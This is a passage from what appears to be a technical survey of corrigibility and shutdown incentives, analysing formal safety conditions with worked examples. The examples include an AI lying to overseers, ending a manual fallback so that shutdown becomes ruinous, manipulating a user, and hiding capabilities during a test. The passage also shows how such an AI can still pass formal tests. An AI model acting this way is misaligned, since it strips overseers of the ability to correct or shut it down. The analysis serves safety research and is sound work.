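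### Non-obstruction and the indispensable AI

Another way to check whether people are in control is to ask what would happen if they changed their minds. Alexander Turner called this idea non-obstruction and suggested that it is one of the underlying reasons for wanting corrigible AI. Carey and Everitt formalise it by comparing the AI with its own absence. An AI *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}].$$

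Non-obstruction is relative to a list of possible changes in the overseers' values, each paired with a change in how they make requests. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to the list if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every change on it. A change preserves vigilance if the overseers remain vigilant wherever they were vigilant before.

The theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. The forward direction reuses the proof of benefit. Obedience concerns what happens when a request is imposed from outside, so it doesn't depend on the overseers' values or on how they usually decide. The changes preserve vigilance by assumption. All but the last step of the earlier proof therefore applies, which shows that the AI weakly outperforms shutdown.

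For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change that exposes any failure. If the overseers sometimes don't ask for shutdown when they should, the change introduces new values that make it arbitrarily bad for the AI to continue in those situations. If the AI would sometimes disobey, the change has the overseers make a request in one of those situations and care enormously about whether the AI complies. With a large enough loss, the AI does worse than shutdown in either case.

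The theorem does not involve caution, so, as the paper notes, a non-obstructive AI can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. This happens in open removal, where the AI easily outperforms shutdown because the overseers get −0.5 with it and would get −6 without it. If they then came to regard a faulty AI as a loss of 10 instead of 5, they would ask for shutdown when the fault appeared, and the AI would obey. They would average −1, which is still better than −6, but with the fallback in place they would have got 2 after the same change of values.

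The removal therefore does not count as obstruction under the test, although it left the overseers 2.5 worse off under their old values and 3 worse off under their new ones. The more damaging the AI makes its own shutdown, the more easily it passes. Removal would fail if the AI were compared instead with a shutdown in which the fallback still existed, since −0.5 is less than 0. But someone would then have to choose a default, as with measures of harm.

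An AI can also be safe without following instructions if it works out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment* and illustrate it with a chatbot whose user is equally likely to enjoy its conversation (a value of 1) or dislike it (−1). The chatbot manipulates the user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise give, then does the opposite of what they say. It therefore shuts down exactly when it should, and the user gets an average value of 1/2, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot. But it becomes obstructive if the user starts to care simply about being obeyed. The last step of the proof that a shutdown-aligned AI is beneficial also relies on caution, so the loophole exists whether an AI follows instructions or acts on its own judgement.

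### Where to set zero

The shutdown case relies heavily on caution, which compares shutdown with an absolute level, zero. Carey and Everitt say that this loses no generality, because one can shift any utility function until zero represents the level one requires. The shift changes which AIs meet the caution condition, even though it doesn't affect anyone's choices.

Adding 6 to every utility in the worked case makes a working AI worth 10 to the overseers and a faulty one worth 1. Shutdown is worth 6 with the fallback and 0 without it. The overseers make the same requests as before, and removing the fallback still lowers their expected utility by 2.5, from 8 to 5.5. But the AI that removed the fallback now passes caution, because shutdown leaves the overseers with a utility of 0. It also passes obedience and vigilance, so it is shutdown instructable even though it reduced the value of shutdown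 from 6 to 0 to make sure that nobody shuts it down.

The opposite error occurs when an AI inherits a bad situation. Suppose the organisation closed its manual process years before it acquired the AI, so shutdown causes a loss of 6 from the first day. The AI reports this honestly and changes nothing, yet it fails caution by the same margin as an AI that destroyed a working fallback. It could pass only by providing a new fallback. The result is right as a warning to the overseers, who do average −0.5, but wrong as a judgement on the AI's conduct.

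A relative version of caution, which isn't in the paper, would handle both cases. If $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy under which the AI leaves things alone, the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi_0}[U_{S=0}].$$

The AI that inherited the problem passes because both sides are −6, and the AI that used up the surplus fails because 0 is less than 6. But the guarantee is weaker. The proof then shows only that the overseers do at least as well as if they had always shut down an AI that left things alone, and that outcome may be well below neutral.

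Neither version deals well with dependence that the overseers choose. If an AI works so reliably that the organisation closes its manual process to save money, shutting the AI down becomes just as expensive as if the AI had closed the process itself. The AI then fails both tests because it did its job well, unless the baseline already includes the organisation's decision.

Whether an AI passes these tests also depends on what "shutdown" means. Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and suggest that an AI should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to its user. If $S = 0$ required such a handover, an AI that had ended the manual process might have nobody to hand the work to, and would then fail obedience because it couldn't complete a shutdown when asked. The definition of shutdown would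 then cover part of what caution now measures, and would also have to specify how good a handover must be.

### Averages and rare disasters

Caution is also judged on average across all possible outcomes, including those in which nobody would want a shutdown. An AI can therefore count as cautious even if shutdown is ruinous in the few cases where it matters.

Suppose a fault has a probability of 1 in 100. A working AI is worth 4 to the overseers and a faulty one −190. The manual process is worth 3 when it takes over, so the overseers would normally shut down a faulty AI and average 3.99. Now the AI arranges for the manual process to collapse whenever the fault appears, so that shutdown at that point would cost 200. The expected utility of a forced shutdown is

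$$0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 200 = 0.97,$$

and the AI passes caution. When the fault appears, the overseers face a choice between −190 and −200 and sensibly let the AI run, so it passes vigilance too. Nobody ever shuts it down, and the overseers' average falls to 2.06. The theorem holds, since 2.06 is above zero, but the overseers have lost the shutdown in the only case where they would have used it.

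Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk. Overseers who particularly dread the rare case should therefore count it as worse than −200, and if they put it at −300 the AI would fail. This helps only if someone has thought about the rare case in advance. A stricter condition would require shutdown to be affordable in every situation the overseers might face:

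$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{pa}^H \text{ that can arise.}$$

The AI in the example would fail this condition. If an AI met it, the same proof, applied to one situation at a time, would guarantee the overseers a non-negative expected utility in each situation. But few useful systems could meet it, because ordinary accidents sometimes make stopping any service harmful.

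### Doing without the overseers' values

Both caution and vigilance refer to the overseers' true utility. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the AI's reward subject to the three conditions. It gives the right answer in the worked case, where only the baseline and repair satisfy all three. The AI picks repair because it earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. If it couldn't repair, it would stay with the baseline.

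However, the algorithm depends on an accurate model of what the overseers value. For example, the AI that saves 0.2 by ending the fallback might wrongly model the overseers as no worse off without it. The AI would then predict that they will still ask for shutdown when a fault appears, conclude that all three conditions hold, and end the fallback.

Carey and Everitt concede that if designers knew the true utility function, they could build an AI that maximised it, and instructions would be largely unnecessary. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the designers got the utility function wrong. Other methods have the same problem. For example, the paper's guarantee for utility indifference assumes that shutdown is affordable under every policy the AI might follow, which excludes cases where the AI removes the affordable shutdown option.

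They suggest two existing kinds of penalty, attainable utility preservation and future-task regularisers, as substitutes for caution. Both encourage actions whose effects are small or reversible, and neither requires precise knowledge of what people value. These penalties seem promising for preserving a manual fallback, which is often hard to restart once the people who ran it have left. But repair is also a lasting change, so a penalty on the size of an effect could discourage an AI from fixing itself unless the designers specified which effects to penalise.

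Carey develops this idea in his thesis through what he calls an *impact incentive*. An AI has an incentive to impact a variable if every optimal policy, in at least one circumstance, puts the variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. Such an incentive can exist in a graph whenever the variable and the utility node are both downstream of the decision. The variable need not help produce the utility, so the concept covers side effects.

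In the side-effect variant, ending the fallback is the only optimal policy, and it raises the true cost of shutdown, K, from 0 to 6. The AI therefore has an impact incentive on K for any threshold below 6, but no instrumental control incentive on it. For the reward-seeking AI with all four actions, neither concept captures the danger to K, because lying and repair are also optimal and do not change K.

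Designers can also penalize the AI for its distance from the baseline. If the AI in the side-effect variant lost more than 0.2 for changing whether the fallback exists, it would keep the fallback. The designers wouldn't need to know that shutdown without the fallback causes a loss of 6, only that the fallback was worth protecting. To apply the penalty, they could compare how often the fallback survives under the AI's policy and under the baseline. Carey notes that experiments can measure such distributions but can't observe what would have happened in a particular case.

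Like a penalty for changing users' preferences, this penalty gives the AI an incentive to control the thing the penalty is meant to protect. If the overseers grew confident in the AI and wanted to retire the manual process, the AI would gain by stopping them.

### A working button with a high price

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) likewise aims to make an AI correctable without access to the overseers' true utility. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to humans, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the safety terms outweigh the task. In the basic game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or turn the AI off.

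The switch-access term is

$$U_2 = -\,|p' - p|,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities, on the AI's beliefs before and after its move, that the off-switch works. The AI therefore loses utility if its move changes that probability.

A switch still works if pressing it brings a loss of 6. The probability that it works is therefore 1 both before and after the AI ends the fallback, so $U_2$ stays at zero, its best possible value. It would also be zero if the loss were 600. The formula also penalises any change in the probability, so an AI that repaired a broken switch would lose as much as one that broke a working switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible systems to make such repairs. Finally, the paper says that a switch works if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but it counts any state that follows a press as a shutdown state. Read literally, this definition counts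 even a broken switch as working. Presumably the intended test is whether the AI really stops.

Nayebi's deference term offers more protection because it rewards the AI for waiting for approval and penalises it for acting alone. If the AI proposes to end the manual process, the overseers can refuse, and in the worked case refusing is worth 2.5 to them. They lose this protection if they approve a larger plan without realising that it ends the manual process. The truthfulness term wouldn't prevent that, because it requires only that the AI's statements be true. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information and relies on the low-impact term to make up for this.

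That term adapts attainable utility preservation to an AI that is uncertain about the state of the world. It penalises the average change in the expected values of $k$ auxiliary measures, each between 0 and 1. The paper leaves the choice of measures open and gives access to shutdown and the preservation of a power supply as examples. Ending the manual process changes neither, so the term penalises it only if the designers add a measure for whether that process is available as a fallback. Ending the process would then lower the measure from 1 to 0, for a penalty of $1/k$. A measure for whether the AI is free of faults would also penalise repair, by $1/(2k)$, because repair would raise that measure's expected value from 1/2 to 1.

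The task term includes a payoff for shutdown, $u_o$. If the task payoffs matched the overseers' true utilities, the AI would do worse by removing the fallback, because the average payoff would fall from 2 to −0.5. But this relies on the overseers' values, which the design was supposed to do without, and puts them in the term with the lowest priority.

Nayebi assumes caution as a feature of the game, since none of the five terms produces it, and then uses Carey and Everitt's proof to show that people benefit. The assumption is weaker than theirs because it requires only that $\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P_0}[u_o(S)] \geq 0$, where $S$ is the state of the world and $P_0$ is its distribution before the AI has acted. In the original condition, the expectation depends on the AI's policy, so ending the fallback violates it. Nayebi's expectation is fixed before the AI acts, so in the version with many rounds,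 an AI can end the manual process in the second round and the assumption still holds if it held at the start.

The many-round version could register the loss through its "control meter", which rises by an amount the designers assign to each action. A corrigible AI may not take an action that is expected to raise the meter more than doing nothing would, so designers could forbid ending the manual process by assigning it a positive amount. Nayebi also suggests penalising late shutdowns by multiplying the shutdown payoff by $1-L$, where $L$ is the meter's reading. This works if the payoff is positive. But if the payoff is $-6$, a reading of one half changes it to $-3$, so shutdown appears less bad as the overseers lose control.

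## Which routes to the overseers' decision an AI may use

A designer who wants an AI to fix its own faults but not end the fallback has to let it influence the overseers' decision in some ways and not others. With a causal diagram, the designer can specify this exactly by listing the variables that the AI may not use to gain reward. The views described so far lead to different lists. If manipulation means damaging belief or reasoning, the list needs only the AI's reports. If any incentive to control the request is a problem, the list includes everything that leads to the request. People who want shutdown to remain a practical option would also list its true cost, K.

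### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues showed how to train an AI to ignore chosen routes to its reward. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, so that designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable, so that deliberate influence on it can easily turn out badly. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Nobody can write down which political beliefs a recommender system should encourage, so Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the system's incentive to control those beliefs at all.

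To do this, the designer chooses a default action $\bar a$, such as leaving things alone, and works out what values the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ would take under it. Each candidate action $a$ then gets the utility it would earn if the delicate variables had those default values:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards. This is a nested counterfactual like the ones used earlier to detect incentives, but here it serves as the training objective. An AI trained on it behaves as if its actions had no effect on $\mathbf{Z}$. In the graph that describes this objective, no path runs from the AI's action through $\mathbf{Z}$ to its utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive on $\mathbf{Z}$.

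In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by barging, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it treats the person's position in the river as given.

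Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, but it has a drawback in the shutdown case. Suppose the fallback fails for unrelated reasons and the AI takes its absence as given. The overseers will then keep the AI running even if it is faulty, so the AI earns 1 whether or not it repairs itself and has no reason to do so. (Figures for the shutdown case are original calculations, here and below.) If the designers update the default to the current state at every step, each stage of a fallback's gradual decay also becomes part of the default.

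### Whether the fallback is delicate

The fallback is certainly manipulable, since one deliberate act can end it, but it is less clear that it is subtle. "Keep the manual process running" is an easy goal to state, and a designer could penalise the AI for ending it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty of 11 would likewise solve the problem of barging. Other things that make shutdown disruptive, such as how much the staff have forgotten about doing the work by hand, are harder to specify.

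One of their five reasons for calling something subtle does fit the fallback. Designers may choose not to reward an AI for some outcome in order to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences. An organisation could decide that an AI should have no influence over the terms on which it can be switched off, even if the organisation could write a good reward for them. On this reasoning, real costs belong on the list because of who should control them, whether or not anyone has a false belief.

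Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate variable has a third property, *stability*, which means that the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. A manual fallback looks much less stable, because it costs money, the people who run it leave, and an AI that does its job well gives people a reason to stop maintaining it.

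Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment used a simulated recommender system in which stability did not hold. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty through good recommendations. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw. Stability is also hard to establish in advance. One bad outcome from natural behaviour can disprove it, but they know of no general way to prove it.

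### Three cuts in the shutdown case

The baseline here is the default action. The table shows the score the AI would assign to each act, depending on which routes the designer cuts.

| The AI's act | No cut | Reports cut | Every path to the request cut | Reports and true cost cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False report | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
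| Repair | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal that also saves 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Cutting the path through reports eliminates the AI's incentive to lie but leaves its incentive to remove options unchanged. A penalty for causing false beliefs has the same weakness.

Cutting every path to the shutdown request removes the incentive for removal too, but the AI no longer has a reason to repair itself. It plans as if the overseers will request shutdown whenever the original fault would have appeared, even if it has fixed the fault.

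Cutting the paths through both reports and the true cost gives the result most people would want, since only repair then scores better than doing nothing. This works because the designer thought of both routes. An AI that could keep itself running by pleading for sympathy would still have an incentive to plead, because the designer did not cut the path through the overseers' guilt.

A designer could get the same scores by naming only B, the cost that the overseers believe in, since lying and removal both affect the decision through B. The designer would then have to estimate what the overseers believe, whereas anyone can check whether a manual process exists. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states among the obstacles to their method. Cutting the route through B also removes the AI's incentive to influence the overseers' belief with accurate information.

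In the last row, ending the fallback saves the AI 0.2, and doing so beats the baseline in every column. None of the cuts prevents this, because the saving reaches the AI's reward without passing through the request. As in the earlier example of utility indifference, an AI with no incentive to influence the request still ends the fallback. Repair is still the best option only under the cut through reports and true cost, and if repair is impossible, the AI under that cut also ends the fallback.

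Whether the last cut fails in this way depends on where the designer makes it. Suppose the diagram has a separate variable for whether the manual process exists, with arrows to both the cost of shutdown and the saving. If the designer cuts at that variable instead of at K, the AI is scored as if the process were still running and still had to be paid for, so the saving disappears from its score. Removing the process is then worth 0.5, the same as the baseline. The AI no longer gains from removing it, though nothing stops the AI from doing so by accident. The AI also has no reason to look for this kind of saving, which the organisation may have wanted it to do.

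### When indifference is enough

Cutting every path to the request is the idea behind two older proposals, utility indifference and causal indifference. Let $R^N$ be the AI's normal reward and $R^S$ its reward after a shutdown request. Utility indifference adds compensation to $R^S$ equal to

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]-\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H=0].$$

The AI then expects $\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]$ however likely a request is, so it has nothing to gain by changing that likelihood. Causal indifference doesn't compensate the AI. It imposes each request in turn and adds the results:

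$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

Carey and Everitt describe this as a special case of a path-specific objective. Unlike utility indifference, it gives the AI a reason to stay able to obey, because it includes a world in which shutdown is certain.

If the AI earns reward only for running, both methods leave it with no reason to repair itself. They differ if its reward is instead V, the value of its work. Under causal indifference, repair scores 2.5 and every other act scores −0.5, so the AI repairs itself. Utility indifference averages only over cases in which the overseers let the AI continue. In the baseline, the overseers have already excluded the cases with a fault by switching the AI off, so the average is 4, compared with 2.5 after repair. (This calculation assumes a tiny chance of a stray request either way, so that the averages exist for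 every act.) The AI would therefore prefer to leave its fault alone and be switched off when it appears.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces an AI that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, meaning that shutdown leaves the overseers no worse than neutral on average. The proof needs two assumptions. At least one obedient policy must exist, and once the penalty for disobedience is large enough, the policies optimal under the objective must ensure vigilance and caution. Because the second assumption already includes vigilance and caution, the proof only has to establish obedience. Utility indifference needs stronger assumptions for a weaker result. Both requests must be possible under every policy, the AI must still be able to obey whatever it did earlier, and every policy must be cautious. Even then, obedience is guaranteed only for requests that the overseers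 actually make.

The shutdown case violates the assumption about optimal policies even without the saving. An indifferent AI that is rewarded only for running ranks all four acts equally, so its optimal policies include lying, which undermines vigilance, and removal, which violates caution. With the saving, removal becomes the only optimal policy, and the guarantee fails only because removal violates caution.

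Carey and Everitt give a counterexample of the same kind. An AI can manipulate a person who may or may not want it to shut down, and it benefits from doing so even if the person's request stays fixed. Both kinds of indifferent AI manipulate the person and then obey the resulting request. The person's average utility is then −1/4, which is lower than if the AI had been shut down.

### Who chooses the routes

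Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The choice of default action matters just as much. If the organisation planned to retire the manual process next year, a default that follows this plan would eventually include no fallback, and the AI would no longer be scored as if one existed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes a related criticism of methods that compare people with how they would have changed naturally, because choosing the comparison still involves hidden value judgements.

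A more recent method, *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves much of the choice to an overseer. The agent doesn't pursue long-term reward, and an overseer who considers the future approves or disapproves of each step. The paper uses the same graphical criterion as the control-incentive literature to prove that the agent has a control incentive on the current step's state and rewards but on nothing later. An ordinary reinforcement learner has one on every later state and reward.

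In the fallback example, this removes the AI's incentive to take routes that benefit it only later. If the AI acts today and the fault might appear tomorrow, it gains nothing from lying, removing the fallback or repairing itself just to keep running tomorrow. It still repairs itself if the overseer rewards repair today. The designer doesn't need a complete list of delicate variables, but the overseer has to recognise a bad route when the AI takes it. Ending the fallback still saves 0.2 immediately, so the overseer's disapproval must outweigh that saving. Approval is also a reward that the AI has an incentive to control, so the AI could still gain by describing a plan misleadingly.

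### How the drawing changes the answer

These verdicts all depend on the diagram having separate nodes for reports and costs. Suppose another modeller draws no node for the AI's report and merges the true and the believed cost into one node, called the overseers' state. Arrows run from the AI's decision to that node and from there to the request. Restoring the node to its baseline value cuts the AI's reward from 1 to 0.5 both after a lie and after removal. The AI has an incentive on the overseers' state in both cases, and a designer who cuts the path through that node removes both incentives.

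The merged node can still record that the true cost is 0 and the believed cost is 6 after a lie, while both are 6 after removal. But incentive tests and cuts apply to whole nodes, so a designer can no longer forbid one route and permit the other. If the modeller also merges the value of running, V, into the same node, the designer can't treat repair separately from lying and removal either.

Merging nodes can even make a design look better. A designer who uses the coarser diagram to protect "the overseers' state" also blocks removal of the fallback, without having thought of it. This is luck, because the same designer could have defined the node to cover only the overseers' psychology, which would have left the fallback unprotected. In either case, the designer would see no warning in the diagram.

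*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a deeper version of this difficulty, which it calls a problem of *ontology*, meaning the set of objects a model treats as existing. Causal influence diagrams assume that this set includes objects such as a person's beliefs and preferences and the AI. An AI may not divide the world that way, so its planning might influence a person's mental state without containing anything an observer would recognise as a plan to do so. Translating between its concepts and ours could be computationally infeasible or even impossible.

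This problem should be smaller for the fallback than for beliefs, because a team of people who can do a job by hand is easier to identify than an opinion. But an AI that handles staffing might represent them only as a cost in a budget. Anyone defining a cut on "the fallback" would then have to find everything in the AI's model that represents those people. Interpretability research may help, since researchers have found activity inside game-playing systems that corresponds to human concepts such as the status of a flag.

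Carroll and colleagues also distinguish removing an incentive, by restricting what a system can affect, from hiding it, by training the system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs don't affect certain variables. Path-specific objectives only hide the incentive. The AI's decision still affects the fallback in the real world, and the AI can still end the process while pursuing something else. If the organisation takes control of the process away from the AI, the safeguard doesn't depend on an accurate causal diagram.

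### The overseers as a second decision-maker

So far the overseers' request has been a fixed function of what they observe, but overseers are people with their own goals who can change how they respond. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a framework for such cases. It adds a node for each player's decision rule and shows which other rules and probabilities matter when choosing that rule. It also distinguishes interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made afterwards, to which the players can't adapt.

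We can model the overseers as a player whose payoff is U. If they can see the true cost, their best rule is to ask for shutdown when V is below −K, whatever policy the AI follows. If they depend on the AI's reports, their best rule depends on how often it lies. So the framework has an arrow from the AI's policy to theirs when reports are their only source of information, and no arrow when they see K and V. This difference between lying and open removal holds whether or not we call either of them manipulation.

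*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows for interventions that only some players can see. In its framework, changing a player's payoffs alters the function for a utility node, while hiding or revealing information alters the arrows into a decision. In one example, the prisoner's dilemma is changed so that mutual cooperation sets both prisoners free, but only Alice knows this. If she expects Bob to cooperate, she now does as well by cooperating as by defecting, but Bob still defects. If Alice chooses at random between her two options, the prisoners serve 4.5 years in total on average, compared with 4 in the original game, even though the payoffs changed only to make one outcome better.

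They get the same result by showing Alice the new payoffs, letting her choose, and then restoring the old ones before Bob chooses. The same device expresses the false report about the fallback. Suppose the overseers choose a rule for when to request shutdown, and the intervention raises the cost of shutdown from 0 to 6:

| What happens to the cost | What the overseers see before choosing | AI's expected reward | Overseers' expected utility | Corresponding act |
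|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 6 | The rise | 1 | −0.5 | Open removal |
| Rises to 6 | No change | 0.5 | −1 | Removal that nobody notices |
| Rises to 6, then returns to 0 | Only the rise | 1 | −0.5 | False report |

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds to causal models a list of the actions that a decision allows in each situation. For example, a consumer can't spend more than she has. An AI that destroyed the off-switch would delete "shut down" from the overseers' list. An AI that ended the fallback would leave "shut down" on the list but change what it leads to.

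Their models can also leave a variable open, without assigning it probabilities. One can therefore treat the overseers as the agent and the AI's act as an open input, and ask how well the overseers could do under the best rule available to them. They could get 2 in the baseline and also after the false report, because they could ignore the report and shut down a faulty AI without loss. They could get −0.5 after removal and 2.5 after repair. They actually get −0.5 after the lie, so the lie and removal each leave them 2.5 worse off, the lie by leading them to a mistaken choice and removal by making their best choice worse. The framework covers only one agent so far, and Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents for future work.

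### Concealed removal in a game

Concealed removal can't be modeled just by specifying whether the overseers see an intervention. They see that shutdown now costs 6 but don't know that the AI caused it, and an intervention in this framework comes from outside the game, so it can't be attributed to any player. The AI's act therefore has to be a move in the game, with an information link to the overseers' decision only if the removal is open.

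In the original example this link changes nothing. It matters only if the act tells the overseers something else about the AI. Suppose one AI in ten is hostile, always ends the fallback, and will cause an extra loss of 3 if it keeps running. Other AIs leave the fallback alone, but it fails by accident with probability 0.3. Overseers who know that the AI ended it expect −8 from letting a faulty AI continue, so they accept the loss of 6 and shut it down. Overseers who know only that the fallback has gone put the probability of hostility at

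$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.3}\approx 0.27.$$

The overseers expect an extra loss of about 0.81, or −5.81 in total, and let the AI run. Concealment therefore raises the hostile AI's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Without concealment, the AI would have gained nothing by ending the fallback.

These overseers at least considered that the AI might be hostile. Others might never imagine that it could touch the fallback at all. Standard causal games can't represent them, because they assume that all players know which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption and give each player its own diagram, together with beliefs about the diagrams that other players have in mind. (MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams, the models that causal games refine.)

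In their example, an AI mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities. Because it thinks the human can't see how capable it is and won't deploy a highly capable system, it hides its abilities. In fact the human can see them and wants to deploy any AI that reports them honestly, so a highly capable AI fails the test by hiding them. This combination of behaviour isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing.

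For concealed removal, the overseers' diagram would have no arrow from the AI's decision to the true cost, while the AI's diagram would include that arrow and the overseers' mistake. The overseers would respond sensibly given their mistaken diagram. Another extension, the causal Bayesian game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), suits overseers who are uncertain, rather than mistaken, about a game's causal structure.

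### What a fixed response leaves out

The instrumental control incentive applies to diagrams with one decision and compares the AI's optimal policy with a counterfactual request. When the overseers choose their own rule, "the request that would have followed another act" is ambiguous, because they might have kept their rule or chosen a new one after seeing the act. The difference affects the results in the table of interventions, where raising the cost gains the AI 0.5 if the overseers can adapt and nothing if they can't. A game may also have several equilibria, and the AI's best act can differ between them. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

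A modeller could imitate some of this by rewriting the function for the request, but a fixed function leaves out the possibility that the overseers choose their response to influence the AI. Mishra and colleagues represent *commitment* as an intervention that fixes one player's rule before the game begins. In an example they take from earlier work, one player raises its own payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to an apparently inferior action, because the other player then responds differently.

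Suppose the overseers commit to shutting the AI down whenever they believe the fallback has gone, even if that leaves them worse off. A reward-seeking AI now gets 0 from removing the fallback or lying about it, compared with 0.5 from the baseline and 1 from repair. It therefore repairs itself, or does nothing if it can't, and the overseers can still shut it down without loss. The commitment leaves every arrow in the causal graph in place but removes the AI's incentive to end the fallback. This works only if the commitment is binding. Once the fallback had gone, the overseers would get −6 by carrying out the threat and −0.5 by abandoning it, so an AI that expected them to reconsider would remove the fallback anyway.

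The same commitment leaves the overseers worse off if the AI doesn't care about running. The AI in the side-effect variant wants only the saving of 0.2, so the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it. It ends the fallback, and the overseers' commitment then forces them to shut it down, so they get −6 instead of −0.5.

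## Telling deliberate removal of options from a side effect

An organisation whose AI has ended the fallback will want to know why, because what the AI is likely to do next depends on the reason. If the AI wanted to stay on, it will look for another way to discourage a shutdown request, but if it wanted the saving of 0.2, it doesn't care about requests and will look for something else to cut. The reason also matters for blame and for any definition of manipulation that requires intent.

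Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls trying to define it formally "the road to hell". Two of the proposed definitions use causal models and can be applied directly to the fallback.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act been unable to affect it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis intends Rufus's death because he would not have planted a bomb that couldn't affect Rufus, but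 he doesn't intend Sibella's because he would still have planted one that couldn't affect her.

The simple idea fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would still plant it if it could affect only Rufus or only Sibella, so under this idea he seems to intend neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of variables that accounts for the act. They fix these variables at the values the act would give them and ask whether some other action, from a chosen *reference set*, becomes at least as good. If it does, and fixing a smaller set would not be enough, the agent intends to affect every variable in the set. Louis intends to affect both deaths, because staying at home becomes as good as planting the bomb only if both people will die anyway.

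The second step is to identify which values the agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend for the patient to die, even if that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find two faults in this second step. They imagine a recommender system whose users watch whatever suits their taste or is addictive. Some users also fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest reward. The second step implies that the system intends users' viewing only in cases where they fall asleep, although nothing the system shows affects whether they fall asleep. It also implies that the system doesn't intend ordinary viewing, even though that viewing was its reason for showing addictive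 content.

### A definition based on guaranteed outcomes

Ward and colleagues' own definition concerns particular outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting is one assignment of values to the exogenous variables. The worked case has two settings, fault and no fault. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another policy would make that policy at least as good as the one it chose. If the agent acted for several outcomes together, all of them count as intentional, provided that no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have been enough to make the other policy at least as good.

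Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ a policy from the reference set. Let $\mathbf{Y}$ be a set of variables that includes the one in question, and let $\mathbf{W}$ list the settings in which each of them is held at the value it would have under $\pi$. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}\big].$$

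The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the other policy if the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$ happened anyway. Both $\mathbf{Y}$ and the sets of settings must be minimal, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

The test for a control incentive undoes the chosen policy's effect on one variable, while the definition of intention keeps that effect and changes the policy, so the two can give different results. The AI that earns a bonus for disclosing a defect, and has to shut down as a result, has a control incentive on the request. But it doesn't intend the shutdown, because guaranteeing a shutdown even if it stayed silent would only make staying silent less attractive.

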